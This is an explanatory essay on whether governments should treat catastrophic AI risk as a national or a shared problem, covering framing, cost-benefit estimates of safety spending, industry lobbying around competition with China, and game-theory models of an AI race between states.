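# National interest and international cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI

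## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a national or a shared problem?

Governments want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for the wealth and military strength it may bring their own countries. Many researchers, and some officials in those governments, think it could also do harm worldwide. Measures against that harm, such as a limit on the most powerful systems, tend to work well only if several states adopt them, but each state answers to its own citizens and watches its rivals. People who want governments to act therefore have to choose how to present the danger. They can use national-interest framing, which describes the danger's effects on one state's security, wealth or standing, or shared-risk framing, which describes it as a danger to all states or all people. The two overlap, since a danger to everyone is also a danger to each country.

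### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human welfare on a worldwide scale. Bostrom and Ćirković used the term in about this sense in *Global catastrophic risks*, a 2008 essay collection. They set no exact threshold, but they excluded an earthquake that kills 10,000 people and included a pandemic that kills 10 million, even if some region escapes unharmed.

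An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, includes both in its online entry on the subject. The US Congress used a narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which counts only a potential for human extinction. The Act's definitions are now in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. A future in which people live on indefinitely under AI systems they cannot remove would meet the wider definition but not the American one.

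Three routes from AI to a global catastrophe matter most here. Loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that they have "no clear path to regaining control". Misuse means a person, group or state uses AI to do harm they could not otherwise do, for instance by designing a biological weapon. War between great powers could start or spread if AI in warning and command systems produces a false alarm or leaves leaders too little time to check one.

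The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, has sections on malicious use and loss of control but none on war between states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report, covers war at length. One of its examples is the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a satellite warning of a missile attack. If both sides use AI, officers in one country may also mistake a malfunction in the other's system for a deliberate signal.

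### What a national interest is

A state's national interest is, roughly, what is best for that state and its people in their dealings with the rest of the world. In *Morality and Foreign Policy*, Kennan (1985), a former American diplomat, identified its parts as military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. He saw a government as an agent, much like a lawyer or a doctor, whose first duty is to the society it represents, whatever moral impulses some members of that society may feel. National interest in this sense can include preventing a worldwide catastrophe, since one that killed the state's own people would destroy their well-being.

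The list includes no method for weighing its parts, and scholars have never agreed on who gets to decide. James Rosenau, in the encyclopedia article *National Interest*, sorted them into two camps. Objectivists hold that a country has a true interest, which its leaders can get wrong. The best known of them, Hans Morgenthau, defined that interest by the nation's power relative to others. Rosenau objected that power includes things like morale, which nobody knows how to measure, and that adding up its components first requires a view about what the power is for. Subjectivists hold that the national interest is whatever officials settle on after the groups in a society have pressed their demands. They must therefore say that Hitler served the German national interest when he launched the Second World War. Their view also leaves out anyone without a spokesman, including, in Rosenau's examples,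 future generations.

For AI, the disagreement means that an objectivist can tell a government it has misjudged its own interest in racing ahead, while a strict subjectivist can only try to change what officials want. Rosenau thought the concept of national interest had little future as a tool of analysis, but he expected politicians to keep using it to win support. National-interest framing consists of claims of that kind.

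### What a frame is

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". People do this to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what to do. Entman's example was American news coverage during the Cold War. Reporters treated a foreign civil war as a problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheist aggressors, and endorsed US support for the other side.

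Entman also described an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. When the psychologists described the same programmes by the number who would die, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

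That experiment is a poor model for arguments about AI because its two descriptions carried identical information, and only the wording changed people's answers. Arguments about AI are more like another of Entman's cases, surveys about AIDS in the United States. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Both considerations were real, and each question drew attention to one of them. An official who changes course after hearing AI described as a shared danger may likewise have learned something, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole change to rhetoric.

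Frames also affect debate by leaving options out. According to Entman, before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders and journalists debated whether to go to war immediately or to try sanctions first and go to war later. They rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so it gained few supporters. Similarly, if debate about AI covers only how best to beat a rival, mutual limits could drop out of consideration without anyone having argued against them.

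### Three choices inside one word

"Framing AI as a shared risk" can mean at least three different things, and people who use the phrase often don't say which.

One difference between treating AI risk as a national problem and as a shared one is whose welfare counts. Scholars of security call the thing that needs protection the referent object. In national security, the referent object is the nation. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a framework in which the referent object is humankind and the time horizon is generations.

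Another question is whether a state judges its gains on their own or against a rival's. Suppose an agreement costs one country 2 percent of its income and its rival 4 percent. A government that looks only at its own income would count this as a loss, but one that cares about relative gains, meaning its gains compared with its rival's, may count it as a success.

The remaining choice is whether to name the rival or the technology as the threat. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found both views among experts. Adherents of what they call the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all fields, to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They expect AI to take over AI research and a small lead to grow until nobody can close it. The leader could then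 build weapons that easily disarm its opponents, so they fear a rival getting there first. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect that nobody will be able to control such a system, so it matters much less who builds it.

So this choice depends partly on the factual question of whether the builders of a superintelligence could control it. Some experts, whom Amadori and colleagues place under a replacement doctrine, accept neither picture. They expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the military balance or ending civilization. A minister who agrees with them may find both threats exaggerated. How a threat is named also matters to scholars of securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

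The three choices can be made separately. Kennan counted American interests and still considered major war a greater danger than almost anything the Soviet Union could do short of war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI commentator whom Amadori and colleagues cite for the dominance doctrine, wants the United States to pull decisively ahead of China and then offer it something like an arms control deal, with shared benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

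### One policy, argued six ways

Two rival states could, for example, agree to limit the computing power that any company may use to train a single AI system. A minister could argue for or against this hypothetical policy from any of the starting points above.

| The minister's starting point | For the ceiling | Against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Only our own citizens count | An AI system that escapes control would kill our people too. | Our patients and workers would wait longer for better medicine and higher pay. |
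| Everyone counts | The ceiling lowers a danger to eight billion people. | The poorest countries have most to lose from slower science. |
| Gains count on their own | Both countries become safer, and it doesn't matter which gains more. | Both countries give up growth to avoid a danger nobody has measured. |
| Gains count against the rival's | The rival is catching up, and the ceiling stops it short of overtaking us. | We are ahead, and the rival would draw level while we wait at the ceiling. |
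| The rival is the threat | With inspections, the ceiling keeps a decisive weapon out of the rival's hands. | The rival will cheat, and we will have disarmed ourselves. |
| The technology is the threat | Nobody knows how to control systems above the ceiling, whoever builds them. | Researchers need large systems to learn how to control them. |

None of the starting points settles the matter, but the evidence that could change the minister's mind differs from row to row. A minister who fears the rival wants to know whether inspectors could catch a secret training run. One who fears the technology wants to know how research on controlling AI is going, and may care less about cheating, because one country building the technology in secret is still better than two countries building it.

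The difference between fearing the technology and fearing the rival grows if the other state refuses to sign. A minister who fears the technology would see that a ceiling at home alone still removes some of the dangerous systems, though perhaps too few to matter, while one who fears the rival would think it helps an enemy. States make most real decisions about AI with some doubt about what the other side will do, and naming the rival as the threat does the most to rule out restraint under those conditions.

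### A danger to humanity is a danger to each nation

Human extinction would spare no country, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would still have strong reason to prevent it. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would save eight million lives in expectation among the world's eight billion people. About 340,000 of those would be among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, which is more than the number of Americans who died in battle in the Second World War.

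Kennan made the same argument about nuclear war and environmental ruin. Giving priority to those dangers had, he wrote, "a basis in national interest", quite apart from morality, and only afterwards did he add a moral case. American law follows the same logic. In the 2022 act, Congress filed global catastrophic risk under domestic security and told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of it. (After the initial report, the U.S. Code requires a new one only every ten years, a slow rhythm for AI.)

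National and shared interests overlap less for catastrophes short of extinction. Some regions may escape, and a government may bet that its own country will be spared or that its rival will suffer more.

National reasoning leaves out foreigners, who from an American government's perspective are about 24 of every 25 people extinction would kill. It also tends to leave out people not yet born, whose absence is a large part of what makes extinction worse than other disasters. But the American figure given earlier is already large enough to justify a good deal of caution, so these omissions can't fully explain why a government would take little. The way national reasoning distorts judgement probably matters more, because a government that measures every step against a rival can come to see a safety measure as a concession. Kennan himself defended the national interest on the condition that a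 state conceive its security "reasonably, not extravagantly" and grant that the security needs of others were as legitimate as its own.

### Why the United States and China matter most

A limit on the largest training runs restricts only those who could exceed it, and the companies closest to doing so are mostly American, followed by Chinese ones. Amadori and colleagues name Meta in the US and Alibaba in China among the established firms that have made superintelligence or human-level AI a goal. Strategists in each country also see the other as their rival, and since both countries have nuclear weapons, a war between them is one way a catastrophe could happen.

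States other than the United States and China have some leverage. Dutch and Taiwanese firms, for example, make machines and chips that AI companies everywhere depend on. But a country with no large training runs gives up very little by calling AI a danger to all humanity. It bears the risk and has no lead to lose, so treating the risk as shared also serves its national interest. Evidence on whether this framing can move a government to act against its apparent advantage has to come mainly from the United States and China. Their 2026 talks on AI are therefore stronger evidence than a declaration with many more signatures.

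### Words, positions and conduct

A government can change what it says about AI, what it will accept in a negotiation, or what it does. In the example of the invented ceiling, its words would change if its president began to call uncontrolled AI a threat to every nation. Its negotiating position would change if its delegation used to refuse inspections of its data centres and now offered them. Its conduct would change if a regulator stopped a company's training run at the ceiling, or if officials let inspectors in.

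A government can call AI risk a shared problem without treating it as one. Kennan observed that governments readily sign high-sounding phrases when these are too vague to restrict them. His examples included the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, and the human-rights passages of the Helsinki accords of 1975, which he called declaratory rather than contractual. He was probably too dismissive of Helsinki, since dissidents in the Soviet bloc organized to hold their governments to the text, though it had force only because of such efforts.

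AI creates a further gap between a country's position and its conduct, because governments mostly don't build the systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons and the internet, which began inside government, and stresses how many private actors AI involves. If a negotiator promises to respect a limit on AI, the promise has no effect until someone makes companies comply.

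A government can also change its conduct without changing how it talks about AI risk. It might halt a training run after an accident at home without ever describing the risk as one shared by humanity. Even when language and conduct change together, the new framing may not be the cause, since a state that has fallen behind in AI has its own reasons to support limits on development. Crediting the framing requires some idea of what the government would have done under the old language, which is hard to establish. Speeches and communiqués are public, but negotiating positions emerge slowly and much of what happens inside data centres stays secret, so there is more evidence about what governments say on AI than about what they do.

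## Why would a government neglect a danger to its own citizens?

A worldwide catastrophe would kill a government's own citizens too, so indifference to foreigners can't fully explain why a government would do little to prevent one. Other reasons are domestic, and lie in how officials count costs and benefits and in what politicians and companies stand to gain. Most of these would apply even if the country had no rival.

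### Safety as a global public good

Economists call street lighting a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Protection from human extinction is a public good for the whole world. When one country pays to make AI safer, people in every other country become safer too, so each government has a reason to wait and let another pay.

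The strength of that reason depends on how much of the benefit goes to the country's own citizens. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. In a world of 8.2 billion people, it saves 820,000 lives in expectation, including 34,000 in a country of 340 million, roughly the population of the United States. The US government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules, according to Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school. Such figures reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. At $10 million per life, the measure is worth $340 billion to the country's own citizens and $8.2 trillion to the world.

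The national benefit is only about 4 percent of the total, so a government that disregards foreigners can reject measures that are well worth their cost to humanity. A measure costing $1 trillion would be one example, since it would not be worthwhile for one country acting alone. If it cost $50 billion, though, it would return almost seven dollars for every dollar spent without counting anyone abroad, and a government that rejected it would be failing its own people. National selfishness can therefore explain why a large country rejects very expensive measures, but not why it rejects cheap ones. It explains more in a small country. The same measure would bring five million people a benefit of $5 billion, and their government might sensibly leave it to others.

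A government can also wait for others to deal with a danger only if another government is able to do so. Norway can hope that the United States will fund research on controlling AI, but the United States can't leave the regulation of American companies to Norway.

### When a rival carries on regardless

The $340 billion figure is based on the assumption that the measure works whatever other states do. This is roughly true of published safety research, which engineers in a rival country can use too, but much less true of a limit on training large AI systems.

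Suppose such a limit would cut the chance of extinction by the full 0.01 percentage points if both leading states adopted it, and would cost each of them $100 billion in lost growth. If the rival refuses and its systems restore half the danger, the benefit at home falls to 17,000 lives, or $170 billion, which still exceeds the cost. But if the rival builds much the same systems a few months later and restores nine-tenths of the danger, the benefit falls to 3,400 lives, or $34 billion, and a government that counts only its own citizens should refuse the limit. The benefit could even become negative if restraint at home let a less careful rival build the systems first, a possibility studied in models of races.

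A government that refuses for this reason may care a good deal about its citizens but lack a partner. This failing differs from turning down the $50 billion measure and needs a different remedy.

### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it ignores foreigners and future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next 100 years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly, these come to about 1.85 percent per decade. Each American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten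 years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then estimate the cost of a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. The package would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and get $1.27 trillion. They then reduce this by 7 percent a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end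 of the decade. That leaves $646 billion, about 80 percent of which goes to Americans already alive.

AI accounts for no more than $10 billion of the package's cost. By the same calculation, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

Self-interest also justifies more spending when countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that would cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition of countries that split the bill, even if each counts only its own citizens.

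The weakest number here is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement, and on their cautious figures the package needs a reduction of about 0.06 points just to break even. Someone who put the total risk at a tenth of Ord's level would have to believe that the package removes more than half of it to reach 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would leave much more room for error.

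A package of measures can also pass the test even if some of the measures in it fail. Shulman and Thornley accept that measures can reduce each other's value: if a monitoring network has already halved the danger from an engineered pathogen, making laboratories safer will prevent less harm. The value of a protection can also depend on unrelated dangers. In an example from the American Economic Association, a society that has just eliminated the threat of catastrophic climate change should be somewhat less willing to pay for a defence against asteroids, because it can now accept more risk elsewhere. These objections affect how large the budget should be, but they don't support a budget near zero unless the danger is tiny.

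Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, noted that cost-benefit analysis has a substantial role in American policy on car safety and air quality but has largely not been applied to catastrophic risk, mainly for procedural reasons. One likely reason is that presidents since Reagan have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, so an agency that proposes no regulation of AI doesn't have to analyse the costs and benefits of doing nothing.

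### Disputed probabilities

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. His rule for how much to spend is

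s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk, and v is the value of an average person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for v, the right-hand side comes to 0.018, so society should spend a little under 1.8 percent of its income. Those are deliberately low values. In the full model, Jones's central assumptions justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade.

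Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, giving no weight to future people. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP on safety was justified in 65 percent of them, and the right amount was zero in 33 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose to sample, since nobody has measured how well safety spending works. A sceptical finance minister who put the risk at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and kept everything else at its central value, would find that even the first dollar of safety spending isn't worth its cost.

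Jones's model does not include a rival, but it can be used to consider the effect of one. If a rival kept developing AI, spending at home could remove a smaller share of the risk. Jones's central figure for that share is half, which puts the right level of spending at 15.8 percent of GDP. That level would fall to 5.9 percent if the share were a fifth, and to zero if it were a tenth.

Much therefore depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and there is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley concede that answers to an earlier survey of this kind shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. An official who prefers not to act can find a respected expert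 who gives a low estimate.

That official would still be making a mistake. Someone who thinks 1 percent and 0.1 percent are equally likely should act on the average, 0.55 percent. Even at a risk of 0.5 percent, the optimal spending in Jones's model is 8.3 percent of GDP. Disagreement about the odds lowers the amount a government should spend, but on Jones's central values that amount falls to zero only if the official is at least three-quarters sure that the lower figure is correct.

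Governments have set limits for uncertain technological dangers before. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed a ceiling for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 1 percent per decade equals about 1,000 a year per million, although it covers war and pandemics as well as AI. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably dislike the comparison, since they consider existential risk from AI speculative. They complain that no elected body has set a limit for AI and that developers have filled the gap. Without an official limit, officials never have to declare that the risk exceeds it.

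### Discounting and future generations

Governments also give future benefits less weight than present ones. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies have used discount rates between 2 and 7 percent a year. The usual justifications are that money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer to have good things sooner. A life saved fifty years from now counts for about one thirtieth of a life saved today at a rate of 7 percent, and for more than a third at 2 percent.

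Over such periods the choice of discount rate can decide whether a policy looks worthwhile. It matters less for a danger that may arrive within a decade. If the $340 billion benefit in the earlier example came ten years from now, it would still be worth about $173 billion at the 7 percent rate. Discounting is therefore a weaker excuse for a government that expects powerful AI soon.

Leaving out people not yet born has a larger effect. When Jones gives weight to just one future generation, equal in size to the present population, the recommended spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Shulman and Thornley nevertheless warn against basing policy on the interests of future people. So many people might live in the future that counting them fully would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would abandon any government that tried to impose those sacrifices.

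They propose that governments spend only as much on the distant future as living citizens are willing to contribute. If each American contributed $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion, which they think would pay for extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again. This willingness may be fairly easy to increase. In one survey they cite, 23 percent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that a few survive. The figure rose to 50 percent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences.

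### Elections and invisible success

A president who funds the package cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over ten years. In 999 decades out of 1,000, the package makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, and voters see only its cost. A president who ignores the danger will probably not face a catastrophe in office, since a risk of 1.85 percent per decade is less than 1 percent over a four-year term. Shulman and Thornley think politicians and regulators lack incentives to push for such measures, especially while most of the public knows little about the risks.

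Pandemics are a test of how much these domestic incentives matter, because the danger was no longer speculative after Covid-19. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. On that basis, spending up to $32 billion a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the historical rate. Yet the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 included only about $2 billion in new spending, and legislators cut a further $2.7 billion from another bill before it became law.

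In this case the dead were the government's own citizens, the probability could be estimated from experience, and protecting Americans did not require a rival's consent. The United States still spent far less on protection than its own methods would justify. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that blames neglect of AI risk entirely on geopolitics or on the strangeness of the danger. The example is a little unfair to politicians, who had just spent enormous sums on the emergency, but it fits a pattern in which governments pay to respond to disasters but not to prevent them, because successful prevention is invisible.

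Shulman and Thornley are more hopeful than this record might suggest. They point out that environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major cause within about six decades, and they expect people who care about catastrophes to push the subject onto the agenda in the same way. If that takes as long as it did for environmentalism, it may come too late for AI.

### Who gains from speed

Reducing the risk of a catastrophe would benefit everybody a little, while the cost of a limit on AI would fall on a few companies. The $340 billion benefit comes to $1,000 for each American, in the form of a drop in their risk of death too small for anyone to notice. Few people will hire a lobbyist to secure that, but a company that stands to lose billions will hire one to oppose the limit.

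AI company executives would die in an extinction too, but each company is in much the same position as a country whose rival won't stop. Jones told Gilson that an AI lab reasons that slowing down won't change what happens, and that it should stay in the race because it may be more careful than its competitors.

Competition with China gives companies an argument that officials find hard to resist. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) observed that leading labs once talked about benefits for all humanity but later began to warn that China might build very powerful AI first. She saw commercial reasons for the change, since the warning helped labs avoid unwanted regulation and was practically the only way to win bipartisan support in the US for public funding. But she also found a deep conviction in the early writings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that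 the first to build such AI would take everything. The belief could be both sincere and good for business, and public statements don't show which consideration came first.

### China as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest record of how companies and officials have used this argument. In March 2025 the US government was collecting advice for a national AI plan. OpenAI warned that state laws could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful systems quickly. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was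 to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but the moratorium did not become law.

Technology companies had already used the argument about Chinese competition to oppose rules unrelated to AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate appearance in 2018 included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

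Abiri finds a narrower version of the same pattern in China. The final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and political controls on content. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about motive is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. Still, China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so short terms of office can't be the only reason governments go easy on AI developers.

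Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks this makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. His best evidence concerns whether a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, the best American model was 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.7 percent ahead in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI.

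A ranking of chatbots is weak evidence of military power, and the figures stop in early 2025. They also support arguments both for and against slowing down. If a lead lasts only months, a country gives up less of lasting value by slowing down, but a delay of a few months is also enough to lose the lead. Abiri answers that the advantage would be temporary and the risks permanent. This is persuasive if the risk is losing control of AI, but less so if a rival could do something irreversible with a short lead.

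Much of the research Abiri cites on whether rules slow companies down concerns environmental regulation. One review found that the effects of such regulation on competitiveness were generally small, which may or may not be true of AI regulation. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lowering safety standards to move faster would make the United States less secure, because it would put unreliable AI into American defence systems and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. This argument appeals to the national interest, though they also want military AI to comply with international humanitarian law.

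Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously reply that falling behind would itself harm national security. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose extraordinarily grave threats to the United States within two to three years, yet he opposed a pause because it would give power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Werner criticizes the companies but also believes AI is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage. This harm belongs in the same calculation as the benefits of safety. If a delay raised the chance of a war that killed 3.4 million Americans by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 34,000 lives, which would cancel the whole national benefit of the measure in the earlier example.

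How much a safety rule would reduce a country's lead over a rival depends mostly on how long it delays developers and whether the rival accepts a similar rule. A country that halted development alone for a year might well lose an important lead. Requiring developers to test models before release or report accidents would usually delay them much less, so officials who cite competition with China to oppose such rules should give the public an estimate of the delay.

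## When does self-interest lead states to race, and when to hold back?

A government deciding on a safety rule has to guess whether its rival will adopt one, and the rival has to guess too. Game theory is the study of choices like these, in which each side's best move depends on the other's. In most game-theory models of an AI race, the players are assumed to care only about themselves. Some of these models end in a race and others in restraint, mainly because their assumptions differ about what winning is worth, how bad a catastrophe would be, and whether one side's restraint affects the other.

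### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

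Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a country at the baseline has a 30 percent chance of beating a rival that accelerates. If the shared cost is 10, the two countries can expect these payoffs, with ours given first:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep to the baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| We accelerate | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

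We do better by accelerating, whatever the rival does. We score 66 instead of 60 if the rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 34 if it isn't. The rival reasons the same way, so both accelerate and score 50, when both could have scored 60 by being cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. The argument that "if we don't build it, they will" has the same structure, and the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that argument. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each side would gain by breaking it.

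If the shared cost is 30, the choice changes:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep to the baseline | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| We accelerate | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

A country now does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (60 against 46), but it still does better by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate (30 against 14). This is a trust game (also called a coordination game, stag hunt or trust dilemma), in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the countries could end up in either.

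In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) > c

where x is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one. With the numbers above, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so any shared cost above 16 turns the dilemma into a trust game. The same payoffs imply how much trust a country needs. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 16/c, which is 53 percent when c is 30 and 27 percent when c is 60.

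A greater shared danger therefore makes restraint easier, but in this model it can never make it safe. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries face the full danger, and a country that slows down only loses ground. This follows from the assumption that a second reckless country adds no danger beyond what the first creates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might be worse than one.

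*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers projects in which AI systems improve themselves, and compares the case where the risks of two projects add up with the case where the second project adds no risk. Its results can be reproduced simply by assuming that each project earns its builder 1 and costs both sides r. If the risks add up, an r of 3/4 produces a prisoner's dilemma, while at 3/2 a state would refuse to build even if its rival went ahead. If the second project adds no risk, an r of 3/2 produces only a trust game, in which each state holds back if it expects the other to do so. The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases, and where it lies matters a great deal to a state considering stopping alone.

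### How much safety racers give up

States can also race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team also has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

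A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. By cutting safety slightly, a team improves its chance of winning, which matters more the greater its enmity. But it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. When no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, these effects balance at a chance of disaster of

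1 − μ / (enmity × number of teams)

or zero if that number is negative. With μ at 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five such teams have an 80 percent chance. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, the chance is zero. They are just as selfish as before, but a rival's success is now tolerable enough that cutting safety isn't worth the risk.

If the two bitter rivals know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead.

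The result depends on enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues cap at 1 so that no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. On their scale, a disaster also can't be worse than defeat by more than the value of a success, and for the most hostile teams the two are equally bad. The model therefore can't represent a government that dreads defeat but thinks human extinction would be far worse.

### When winning is dangerous too

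In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence is dangerous even for the likely winner. Their argument assumes, as people who want the United States to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

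A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Decisive superiority would require AI to improve very suddenly, since other states could match or sabotage gradual progress, but AI is hardest to control when it improves suddenly. Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory in the race might end democracy in the United States.

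Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think inspections could be far from perfect and still suffice.

The numbers are only illustrative. The argument depends on whether a state would rather have nobody build superintelligence than build it alone. A state that mainly wants to survive has good reason to prefer that nobody builds it, because mutual restraint leaves it fairly safe. A state that wants supremacy may prefer to build it alone, and its leaders may welcome greater power at home.

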